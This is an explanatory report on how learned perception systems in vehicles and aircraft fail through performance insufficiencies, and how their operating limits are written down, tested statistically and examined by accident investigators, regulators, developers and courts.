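# Validating, monitoring and investigating learned systems in safety-critical operation

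## How learned systems fail and who investigates them

A learned system is one in which engineers have fitted at least one safety-relevant function to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Examples include cars that steer themselves along a motorway and programs that mark suspected tumours on a scan. A system is safety-critical if a malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers have long had good methods for making safety-critical systems dependable, but they developed those methods for parts that break and instructions that people wrote, and a learned function can hurt someone even when all the parts work and the instructions run correctly.

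*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, discusses this problem at length and describes practice as of the end of 2024.

### A detector that works and still misses

Take a camera-based vehicle detector, a program that receives images from a camera behind a car's windscreen and reports where the other vehicles are. Its developers start by collecting images. Annotators draw a box around every vehicle in every image and attach a label such as "car" or "lorry". The detector itself is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes and computes a loss, a number that grows with each missed vehicle, wrong label or misplaced box. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, again and again, to bring down the average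 loss over all *n* training images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(\text{network}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is the set of boxes annotators drew for it. The engineers then run the network on images they kept out of training and count its errors. If they accept the result, they freeze the parameters and install the network in cars. There, the network outputs boxes for each camera image, and other software uses them to decide whether to brake.

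Suppose a detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles in its test images, or 99 per cent. If 200 of the vehicles stood against a low sun, and 40 of the 100 misses were among them, the detector misses 20 per cent of vehicles against a low sun and 0.6 per cent in ordinary light. The 99 per cent figure is correct, but a driver heading west at sunset cannot rely on it. Training has the same weakness because the loss is also an average. The National Academies explain that learning methods reach a low overall error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones.

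The training images may also leave out some of the conditions the car will meet, or the annotators may have missed some bounding boxes. The network may have learned a coincidence in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Sometimes the image holds too little information, as with a distant vehicle in fog. The mix of cases can also change after deployment. A medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients often does worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

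So a car approaches a lorry at sunset, the detector returns no box, and the car does not brake. The camera was in focus, the computer's memory was intact and the program executed each line as its programmers wrote it. An engineer looking for a fault would find none. A fault is a departure from a specification, such as a cracked lens, a corrupted memory cell or a line of code that contradicts a written requirement, and once somebody finds it, somebody can correct it. The missed lorry is a performance insufficiency. Swapping in a new camera and a new computer with the same software would leave the hazard exactly where it was. (Wrong labels in the training data sit awkwardly between the two, since the annotator departed from an instruction but the resulting network contains nothing that anyone could point to as broken.)

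The same example serves to fix the other terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions (place, weather, speed, users and so on) in which the designers intend the system to work | Motorways, by day or night, dry or wet, up to 130 km/h |
| Validated limits | The part of the ODD for which there is test evidence of adequate performance | The same, without driving towards a low sun |
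| Known limitation | A condition in which the developer had evidence, before the incident, that performance is inadequate | Low sun, once the engineers have seen the 20 per cent |
| Performance insufficiency | A hazard that arises because the system is not capable enough, although nothing in it has broken | The missed lorry |
| Specification gap | A foreseeable situation for which the design states no safe behaviour | A police officer waves traffic onto the hard shoulder, and no design document covers it |
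| Degraded state | A condition in which the system still runs but can no longer perform as it did in validation | Dirt covers part of the lens and the camera keeps sending images |

The term "operational domain" is used in different ways, and the National Academies at one point equate it with whatever the training data cover. It is safer to distinguish the conditions the designers intended, those the network trained on and those the engineers tested, because accidents happen where these differ. A condition can also lie outside the validated limits without being a known limitation. If nobody had sorted the test results by the height of the sun, the 20 per cent would still have been there, and the developer could have said truthfully that it had no evidence of a problem.

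The engineering society SAE publishes a scale of driving automation for road vehicles. A Level 2 car (partial automation) steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and a driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within set boundaries, and a Level 5 system needs no driver and has no such boundaries.

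### Why conventional functional safety does not cover the case

Functional safety means working out how a system could fail and designing it so that the failure does no harm. The general standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, write safety requirements to address them, build to those requirements and verify the result. More critical functions are assigned a higher safety integrity level, on a scale from 1 to 4, and need more redundancy and testing.

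This procedure requires a written requirement, which nobody can write for the detector because nobody can define a lorry in terms of pixels. The National Academies point out that a learned component's training examples stand in for its specification, and that this set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. A reviewer therefore has no text to check the network against and must rely on testing. Inspecting the inside of the network helps little. Engineers can see that it extracts features from images, but they cannot identify the gaps in its coverage from its parameters. Existing methods are also poor at recognising when a new image is unlike anything in the training data.

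The best accuracy the National Academies cite on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is 97.0 per cent, while a common requirement in safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. An error rate of 3 per cent is 30 million times that limit. The comparison is rough because ImageNet counts wrong labels on single photographs, whereas integrity targets usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car also sees the same lorry in many successive frames, which gives it more chances to identify the lorry, but a low sun can spoil all of those frames at once.

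The committee mentions the obvious remedy of adding sensors of another kind, such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If each sensor missed 3 per cent of vehicles, independently of the others, six would be needed to bring the chance of all of them missing the same vehicle below one in a billion (0.03 to the sixth power is about 0.7 in a billion). Real sensors are not that independent. Although the committee's headline numbers do not quite match, it seems right to conclude that better learning alone will not close the gap and that the rest of the system has to tolerate a detector that is sometimes wrong.

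Standards bodies have recognized this gap. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", complements the fault-based standards by covering systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their capability or are misused in a foreseeable way. But a new standard will not by itself remove the divide the National Academies found between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who use different methods and rarely meet. The researchers also appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, though this is the expert judgement of the National Academies committee rather than a measured finding.

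Aircraft developers generally involve the Federal Aviation Administration early in the design of a safety system, while the US road-vehicle regulator more often gets involved near the end, according to the National Academies. Their committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. Much of what outsiders know about the limits of road-vehicle systems still comes from crash investigations.

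### Who investigates, and with what powers

Four kinds of inquiry can follow the same accident. Each has a different purpose, which determines what its investigators may demand and what they may conclude. The examples here are American bodies because their rules and files are public.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents to prevent them from happening again. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its proceedings have no adverse parties and are not held to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. Its investigators may enter the site, take possession of wreckage, copy relevant records of any date, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court. The Board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. At the end of an investigation, it states one or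 more probable causes and issues safety recommendations, which it cannot enforce.

The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. Its investigator-in-charge may admit a manufacturer as a "party" that supplies technical staff. This help is hard to do without when a learned system is involved, since the manufacturer may be the only one able to decode the logs. As safeguards, the NTSB excludes lawyers, litigants and insurers, and analyses the facts itself. Parties may propose findings but have no vote on the probable cause, and a party that withholds information can lose its status. A bigger limitation for this report is that the NTSB is responsible for investigating every civil aircraft accident in the United States but only selected highway accidents, so most crashes of cars with learned functions never receive this kind of investigation.

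**The regulator's defect investigation.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates whether a group of vehicles shares a safety-related defect. Other defects are outside its jurisdiction, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. After screening complaints and other reports, the agency may open a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within eight months. It may then open an engineering analysis, for which NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of 18 months. According to Chakraborty (2026), the agency needs the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Edmunds notes that manufacturers make most recalls voluntarily, though often after the agency has started to investigate, and that the agency can also order a recall.

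In an open case, NHTSA is investigating a learned system's possible performance insufficiency as a possible defect. On 17 October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, to assess whether it could detect and respond to reduced visibility on the road. NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, after about 17 months, which was roughly twice the target. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, describes the concern as a potential failure to detect when poor visibility "degrades FSD's performance" and to warn the driver in time. That description could apply even if no part of the system were broken.

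The regulator's letter makes 24 numbered demands. Electrek (2026) reported that one is for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"; Tesla had earlier removed radar from its cars. The title alone does not show what the document contains, but the demand shows that a regulator can ask what a developer knew about a limitation as well as how the product behaves.

A developer reviewing a failure of its own system has the logs, the exact software version, the training data and access to the people who chose them, all of which outsiders lack. It needs no legal power to examine its own files, but it cannot compel anyone else to share theirs. It is free to reach its own conclusions and need not disclose them unless some other duty applies. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that signs the NTSB's party agreement and then reviews its own processes because of the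 accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. The company may mark parts as privileged, and the Board then decides whether the investigation requires their publication. An internal review is usually the quickest route to a repair, but it is weak as a public account because the reviewer has an interest in the outcome. The National Academies therefore want an independent body to analyse incidents.

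**Litigation.** A civil lawsuit decides who must pay. Each side can use discovery, the court-supervised procedure for obtaining documents and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge or jury then decides liability and damages. If the parties settle first, as they often do, there may be no public finding. Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from it. This bar applies to the Board's own report, which includes its finding of probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines separately in *§ 835.2 Definitions*. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a judge threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. A claimant's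 experts therefore have to build their own analysis on the factual record.

The four can reach different results on the same crash without contradicting one another. The NTSB might name the missed lorry and an inattentive driver together as the probable cause, while NHTSA finds no defect across the fleet, the developer retrains its network and a jury awards damages. For a learned system, though, all of them need the answers to the same three questions:

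1. Was the system inside its limits?
2. Did it do what its designers meant it to do?
3. Who knew of the limits, and did they act on them?

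## Writing down the limits within which a system has been validated

An investigator can say whether a system was inside its limits only if somebody wrote them down beforehand, in terms that can be compared with recorded facts such as speed, rainfall and time of day. For road vehicles, the usual starting point is *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 34503. It provides a vocabulary and a format for describing an operational design domain. ISO lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published version.

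ISO 34503 applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, and it covers neither test procedures nor requirements for monitoring operating conditions. A developer can therefore follow it fully and still have only a statement of intent. Turning that statement into validated limits takes six steps, and ISO 34503 helps most with the first four.

### From a condition to a limit that someone can check

The developer begins by listing the conditions. ISO 34503 sorts them into scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, particles in the air and radio connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each group has subcategories. Weather, for example, includes rainfall, which is graded by intensity. A developer who lists a broad condition also claims everything under it, so listing "rain" includes cloudbursts. Similarly, naming a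 zone claims everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes.

The developer also needs to compare the list with the places where the system will actually drive, which ISO calls the target operational domain. ISO 34503 describes this domain as larger than the ODD in one paragraph and smaller in another, but the important thing is how the two differ. If the target region has fog and the ODD excludes it, the developer must still plan for fog. The National Academies suggest that several teams draw up the requirements independently, since good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid.

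Next, each condition gets a measurable parameter. ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute. For example, it defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm per hour and has developers describe a curve by its radius. A boundary can include time, such as "up to two minutes of heavy rainfall". Recording the instrument also helps, because a weather station 20 km away may measure no rain while the car drives through a shower.

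The third step is to state the required performance in that condition. For the vehicle detector, this might be the distance at which it must detect a stationary lorry and the proportion of approaches in which it must do so. An average over all conditions is not enough, as the low sun case showed. The National Academies recommend setting a separate target for each scenario, with lower error rates where an error would do more harm.

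Fourth, the developer states what the system must do as it approaches a limit. ISO 34503 gives three options: the system can bring the vehicle to a safe state such as a controlled stop (a "minimal risk condition"), ask the user to take over, or switch to a mode with lower performance. All three take time. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 m during a ten-second handover, so a system that relies on the driver has to anticipate the limit at least that far ahead.

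The fifth step is to name the test evidence, including the report, the software version and the number of runs. ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should not switch on. The validated limits include only conditions with test evidence, even if the ODD includes others.

Finally, the developer records which conditions are excluded, why, and since when. A condition may be excluded because the detector failed under it in tests in March, because it has not been tested, or because it does not occur where the car is sold. The driver may receive the same instruction in all three cases, but after an accident the reason and its date are often the best evidence of what the developer knew.

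### A worked limit for fog

Suppose a Level 3 motorway system uses the detector, and a stationary lorry stands ahead in fog. The system takes 0.5 seconds from detecting the lorry to applying the brakes. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car travels 0.5*v* metres in that time. It then brakes at a constant 6 m/s², which takes another *v*²/(2 × 6) metres. The stopping distance is therefore

$$d = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12}$$

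If fog cuts reliable detection to 60 m, the car must be able to stop within 60 m. Setting *d* to 60 and multiplying by 12 gives

$$v^2 + 6v - 720 = 0, \qquad v = -3 + \sqrt{729} = 24$$

The highest safe speed is 24 m/s, which is 86 km/h or about 54 mph. At 130 km/h, the top of the system's ODD, the same car needs 127 m to stop. If it first detects the lorry at 60 m, it hits the lorry at about 102 km/h.

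A car travelling at exactly 24 m/s stops with its bumper against the lorry, so the developer might write 80 km/h into the limit. The stopping distance is then 52 m, which leaves nearly 8 m to spare. The answer also depends on the road. With braking of only 4 m/s² on a wet surface, the speeds fall considerably:

| Distance of reliable detection | Highest speed, dry (6 m/s²) | Highest speed, wet (4 m/s²) |
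|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 95 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 49 km/h |

The maximum speed also depends on the delay before braking. If the design relied on a driver who needed another 1.5 seconds to start braking, the dry-road maximum for 60 m would drop from 86 to 63 km/h.

One thing is still missing, because the car cannot measure "the distance of reliable detection" while driving. It can estimate visibility, roughly the distance at which a dark object is still distinguishable against the horizon. The developer therefore has to link the two in tests. Say the detector still finds the lorry at 60 m when visibility is 150 m, but no longer does so in thicker fog. The written limit could then look like this:

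| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Fog on a motorway, by day |
| Parameter | Visibility at the car from 150 m to 400 m, averaged over 10 seconds |
| Required performance | Detects a stationary lorry at 60 m or more, in the proportion of approaches set by the safety case |
| Speed, capped by the system | 80 km/h on a dry road, 65 km/h on a wet one |
| Action at the edge | As visibility nears 150 m, slow down and ask the driver to take over; stop if the driver does not respond; refuse to switch on below 150 m |
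| Evidence | Test report, dates, software version and number of approaches |
| Exclusions | Visibility below 150 m (tested, detection too short: known limitation); fog at night (not tested) |

Investigators can use precise limits to work out what went wrong in a crash, but a manual's warning that "the system may not work in fog" is too vague for this. Suppose a car strikes a stationary lorry on a dry road by day. If the log shows visibility of 200 m and a speed of 110 km/h, the system broke its own speed cap, and engineers should look for a fault. At 75 km/h in the same fog, the car was within its limits, so something the developer had validated failed, most likely the detection. If visibility was 90 m, the system should already have slowed and handed over control, and the investigator would ask why it had not.

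The manual's sentence does not distinguish between these three accidents. It is equally true of a detector that works up to 200 m in fog and one that works up to 20 m, and "may not" neither permits nor forbids anything. The driver cannot tell from it when to take over, and the developer can cite it as a warning after any crash in mist.

### Finding the conditions that matter

Low sun is a less obvious condition than fog. *Road vehicles* (ISO 21448, 2022), ISO's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, gives developers a procedure for finding such conditions and deciding what to do about them. ISO notes that the hazards it covers are particularly relevant to machine learning.

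The aim of ISO 21448 is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in the specification or in the performance of the system as built. An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without causing harm. It becomes dangerous when a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, sets off hazardous behaviour. In the example, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness with washed-out images, the triggering condition is the low sun, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to brake. A collision follows if a lorry is in the way and nobody intervenes.

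Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition. ISO gives the example of a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system. It does not count deliberate alterations to the system as misuse of this kind.

The work begins with a description of the function and its hazards and a criterion for acceptable remaining risk. Engineers then look for insufficiencies, and the conditions that might trigger them, in the sensors, the planning software and the ways people might misuse the product. Where the system's response is unacceptable, they can improve the system, restrict its function or hand authority to a person, and they then update the specification. Many written limits originate at this step as functional restrictions, such as the 80 km/h cap in fog.

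ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. A lorry in clear daylight is known and safe. A lorry against a low sun was unknown and unsafe, and became known when someone sorted the test results. If the engineers then improve the detector or prevent the system from driving into a low sun, and tests confirm the change, the scenario becomes known and safe. The fourth area, unknown and safe, contains scenarios that the system would handle safely but that nobody has considered.

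Developers evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. They can build a test for each known scenario and measure the result. For unknown ones, they have to rely on methods such as long-term driving on varied roads, which may reveal scenarios nobody had thought of. Such driving can support an estimate of how much unknown risk remains, but it will never produce a complete list of scenarios. ISO also expects developers to keep watching for problems after release, and the 2022 edition added a clause on this. Every list of limits is therefore provisional, so each entry needs a date.

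The current edition, published in 2022, replaced a preliminary version from 2019 and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. ISO now marks it as "to be revised". *Road vehicles*, the revision's page at the German standards institute DIN, gives the project's start date as 14 October 2025. ISO's status entry for the draft, also titled *Road vehicles*, lists it at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. An investigator should judge a developer against the edition in force when the developer designed the car, even if the next edition has different requirements.

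### Limits for the learned component itself

An operational design domain (ODD) for a road vehicle describes the world around the vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU, also wants an ODD for the learned part on its own. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence, EASA (2024) calls this part an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded group of hardware or software items that includes at least one trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA says a developer should define an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the constituent. These terms can cause confusion because in ISO 34503 the ODD belongs to the whole driving system.

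The vehicle detector illustrates the difference, even though it is not an aviation product. The network receives only pixels, with no measurements of distance or weather. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so an object's width in the image is 2,000 times its real width divided by its distance. A lorry 2.5 m wide then appears 83 pixels wide at 60 m. The system's fog limit ("a stationary lorry at 60 m, in visibility of 150 m") becomes a component limit that covers vehicles at least 80 pixels wide, with a stated minimum contrast against the background. The people collecting training and test images can use those figures directly.

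Now suppose the manufacturer fits a wider-angle lens with half the focal length. The fog is the same and the lorry is still 60 m away, but it appears only 42 pixels wide. The system-level description hasn't changed, but the detector is now outside its tested domain. An engineer would discover this on checking the new camera against a component-level ODD.

Deciding which numbers to use is harder when the relevant property of an image is less obvious than its width. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains and proposes a tabular language for both levels. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) says that developers build ODDs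 for road vehicles from scenarios, and it proposes starting from the data for aircraft products instead.

EASA's concept paper is guidance, and its position is still developing. Under Issue 2, the agency will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain nothing at the two highest development assurance levels for aircraft, which apply to the most critical functions. It has since opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 3, which covers more advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on that proposal had closed in March and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas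 of aviation.

### Whether limits in human terms are enough

In a SAFECOMP position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that describing limits in human terms may mislead. People describe a domain by its roads, weather and road users, whereas a network works on arrays of numbers. The network's effective domain is the set of arrays to which it responds correctly, and its boundaries need not match those described in an ODD. In their example, Yolo v5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus, although a painted wall would be inside almost any ODD for city driving. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for people but may not be as hard for a given model.

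The worry is that a developer who tests thoroughly against the human description will believe the system is safe when it isn't. Tightening the ODD and adding data will, in their words, "at best" plug "a few more holes". The detector's test results lend this some support. Excluding low sun from the limits removes only 40 of its 100 misses. The other 60 happened well inside the limits, and no term in the ODD distinguishes them.

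Ryan and McDermid would use the human description to design the model, then examine the model to find where it works. They would use any gaps between the description and the model's working range to refine the description for safety analysis. Engineers would first try to deal with a gap elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if the risk was severe and nothing else worked better.

The paper is short and reports no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Their other example is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software repeatedly changed its classification of her. The collision shows how badly a model can fail on something a person would recognise at once, but it does not show that interrogating the model beforehand would have found the weakness.

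Another, practical reply is that people have to use the limits. ISO 34503 calls for an ODD that the driver or dispatcher can understand, and ISO 21448 treats the user's understanding of a system's limitations as essential to safety. A driver can act on "visibility below 150 m" but not on "the input lies 3.2 standard deviations from the training mean". A dispatcher has to decide at six in the morning whether to send the vehicles out. If a car's log is lost, investigators may have only witnesses and a weather report. Data-based limits can also change whenever the developer retrains the model, which makes them a poor basis for instructions to the public.

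This reply seems right about who needs readable limits, but it does not answer the main objection, because a readable limit can still be wrong. It is sensible to keep the human description as the official one and use the data to look for errors in it. Ryan and McDermid's procedure starts from a human description and has to translate its results back into one, so they are closer to this position than their paper's title suggests.

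A developer can link each row of the written limits to component-level ranges, such as the lorry's width in pixels. The developer can then sort the detector's misses by numerical properties, such as contrast or distance from the nearest training images, and have people look at any clusters. Perhaps 30 of the 60 unexplained misses turn out to be pale trailers in front of pale concrete walls. People can name that condition, so it gets its own row, with a test and an action. If nobody can name what a cluster has in common, the developer can keep it as a numerical threshold for a run-time monitor to check. The developer needs to repeat this process for each new version of the model, and the car should log both the human-readable and the numerical conditions so that an investigator can see where they gave different results.

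Neither description will be complete. The National Academies caution that a learned component's validity depends on whether its training data varied in every way that matters, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

### Common errors

Many published limits use conditions too vague to measure, such as "heavy rain", "poor visibility" or "clear lane markings". Sometimes a suitable parameter exists, such as road grip, but the car has no sensor for it. The developer can then use a substitute, such as whether the wipers are on or the air temperature is below 4 °C, but should record it as a substitute and set the limit cautiously. Wipers also run when the driver washes the windscreen, and a road can stay wet long after they stop.

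Another error is to test conditions one at a time and assume that the system can also handle them together. Suppose the car passes tests at 80 km/h in fog on a dry road and in rain with clear air, so the team approves 80 km/h for both conditions. In fog on a wet road, however, the car detects the lorry at 60 m but needs 73 m to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 36 km/h. ISO 34503 addresses this by requiring developers to state how attributes depend on one another. Its example is a system limited to 70 km/h without rain and 40 km/h with it.

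Eight conditions with three levels each give 6,561 combinations, and each would need repeated tests for the result to mean much. A well-chosen set of fewer than 20 tests can include every pair of levels, but it will miss many combinations of three, such as fog, a wet road and darkness. The developer should therefore list the untested combinations and either exclude them or give an engineering reason for believing they are safe. Otherwise, a reader may assume that any combination of permitted conditions is also permitted.

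The third error is to state a limit in the owner's manual but let the system run outside it. If the manual restricts the system to motorways but the software lets drivers switch it on in a city street, the developer knew of the limit and left its enforcement to the driver. Under ISO 34503, the system should compare current conditions with its ODD and reject attempts to switch it on outside that domain. The standard is not aimed mainly at Level 2, so the developer of a Level 2 car may argue that a warning to the driver is enough. That argument is harder to sustain under ISO 21448, which also covers Level 2, because a driver who ignores or never reads the manual is surely foreseeable.

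A developer may have good reasons not to enforce a limit automatically. The car may be unable to sense the condition, or a sudden shutdown may be more dangerous than carrying on for a few seconds. The developer can then record beside each written limit who or what enforces it. If the driver enforces it, the developer also needs evidence that drivers notice the condition and respond in time.

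## Testing performance inside the limits

To fill in the evidence row of the fog limit, the developer must link each test to a safety requirement, then run enough tests to support the claimed performance. After an accident, investigators can learn from this record what the developer tested, how thoroughly, and what the results had already shown.

### From a safety requirement to a test record

The University of York's AMLAS method links tests to requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument and its evidence. Together the arguments form a safety case, a structured argument that the learned component is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34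 pieces of evidence.

The first stage starts from the hazards of the whole car. Engineers decide which part of each safety requirement falls to the learned component, without yet mentioning networks or metrics. For the vehicle detector, the requirement might be that it reports a stationary lorry when the car is 60 m away. If a radar or a supervising driver shares the task, the component may have to do less, but the developer must document that reliance. AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements are correct. If the hazard analysis overlooked stationary lorries, the car could still hit one even if all the later documents are in order.

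In the second stage, engineers translate the requirement into something they can measure on the network's output. For example, Hawkins and colleagues require each box around a pedestrian to be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. The requirements must cover robustness (for instance, to changes in lighting) as well as performance, and they must address errors that matter for safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph, although both count as one error in an accuracy score.

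In the third stage, the developer sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and then collects three separate sets. Engineers build the model with development data and check it with internal test data. They never see the third set, the verification data, whose collectors look for realistic ways to make the model fail. If the engineers saw an image the model fails on, they could train it to handle that image without fixing the general weakness.

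Part of checking for completeness is counting the combinations of conditions. In the AMLAS example, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check might reveal that there is no image of, for example, a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

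In the fourth stage, engineers train candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record their main decisions in a development log. If the models fail more often on images taken in bright sunlight than on others, the engineers may have to go back and collect more such images.

At the fifth stage, verification, each safety requirement needs at least one check by people sufficiently independent of the developers. The National Academies propose that a separate team write its own data requirements and measure the error rate in each scenario. That team should also change image backgrounds to find out whether the model relies on coincidences, such as snow behind bears. Some properties can be proved mathematically, but the results can be hard to use. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving the answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does little to show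 how the model will perform in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers install the model on its real hardware, list the wrong outputs they expect from it and test whether the complete system remains safe when those outputs occur. Good results from another system are a poor substitute for this testing. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The subsystem was not learned, but a developer who moves a trained detector to a new car can make the same mistake.

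The AMLAS records are useful to an investigator because each one answers a different question:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the component | Whether the developer ever required the behaviour that was missing in the accident |
| Data validation results | Which conditions had few or no examples, and why the developer accepted this |
| Model development log | Which settings the engineers chose, including the decision threshold, and for what reasons |
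| Verification log and results | What the verifiers tested, how they kept their data hidden, and how the model did in each condition |
| Erroneous behaviour log | Which wrong outputs the developer predicted, and how the system was supposed to respond |
| Integration test results | Whether the complete system met its safety requirements in the chosen scenarios |

A pre-crash entry about low sun in the erroneous behaviour log would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the limitation. The lack of an entry would be weaker evidence that the developer didn't know, because people don't always write down what they know.

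For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers similar topics. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. It addresses safety requirements, metrics and thresholds, data sets, tests of the component and the integrated system, and the relative roles of virtual and physical testing. It also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument after release.

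ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 instead concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. A developer's statement that it followed the specification does not imply any particular error rate, so an investigator has to read the argument itself.

### How many clean trials are enough

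AMLAS leaves the developer to justify the amount of testing, but statistics sets a minimum. Suppose the detector misses a stationary lorry on a fraction *p* of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the chance of *n* approaches without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a detector's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A detector with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. The test supports no stronger claim than this bound, even though the observed failure rate is zero.

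The shortcut works only if there were no failures. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need roughly 4,700 approaches to support the same claim. If the engineers retrain the detector to remove the miss, the old approaches count towards the new detector only if the engineers can show that nothing else got worse.

Suppose that only 40 of the 3,000 clean approaches took place in fog. The bound for fog alone is then about 7 per cent, which leaves room for a serious weakness. A detector that misses 5 per cent of lorries in fog and none in clear air has a 13 per cent chance ($0.95^{40}$) of passing all 40 fog tests. Its true failure rate over the whole mix of tests is 1 in 1,500, which meets a target of 1 in 1,000 even though it misses 1 lorry in 20 in fog.

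To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog, the developer needs 3,000 approaches in fog without a failure. Every other row of the written limits needs its own 3,000, so 20 rows would need 60,000. Being 95 per cent confident in all 20 rows at once takes about twice as many, because each row adds another chance of passing by luck. For the 16,856 combinations of road sign and conditions, 3,000 images each would come to over 50 million. In practice, developers have to pool conditions. A developer who pools light and heavy rain is claiming that the detector behaves the same in both, and should record the reason for believing it.

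### Trials that are not independent

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty images from one approach may not be, because they show the same lorry in the same fog through the same lens. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 approaches with 30 images each. A common correction divides the number of images by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of images per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 100, and the bound is 3 per cent.

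A test without failures provides no way to estimate $\rho$, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count approaches instead of images. Even the approaches may be too similar if the team made all of them on one test track, with one lorry, on two foggy mornings. An investigator should ask how many different days, places and vehicles the reported number covers.

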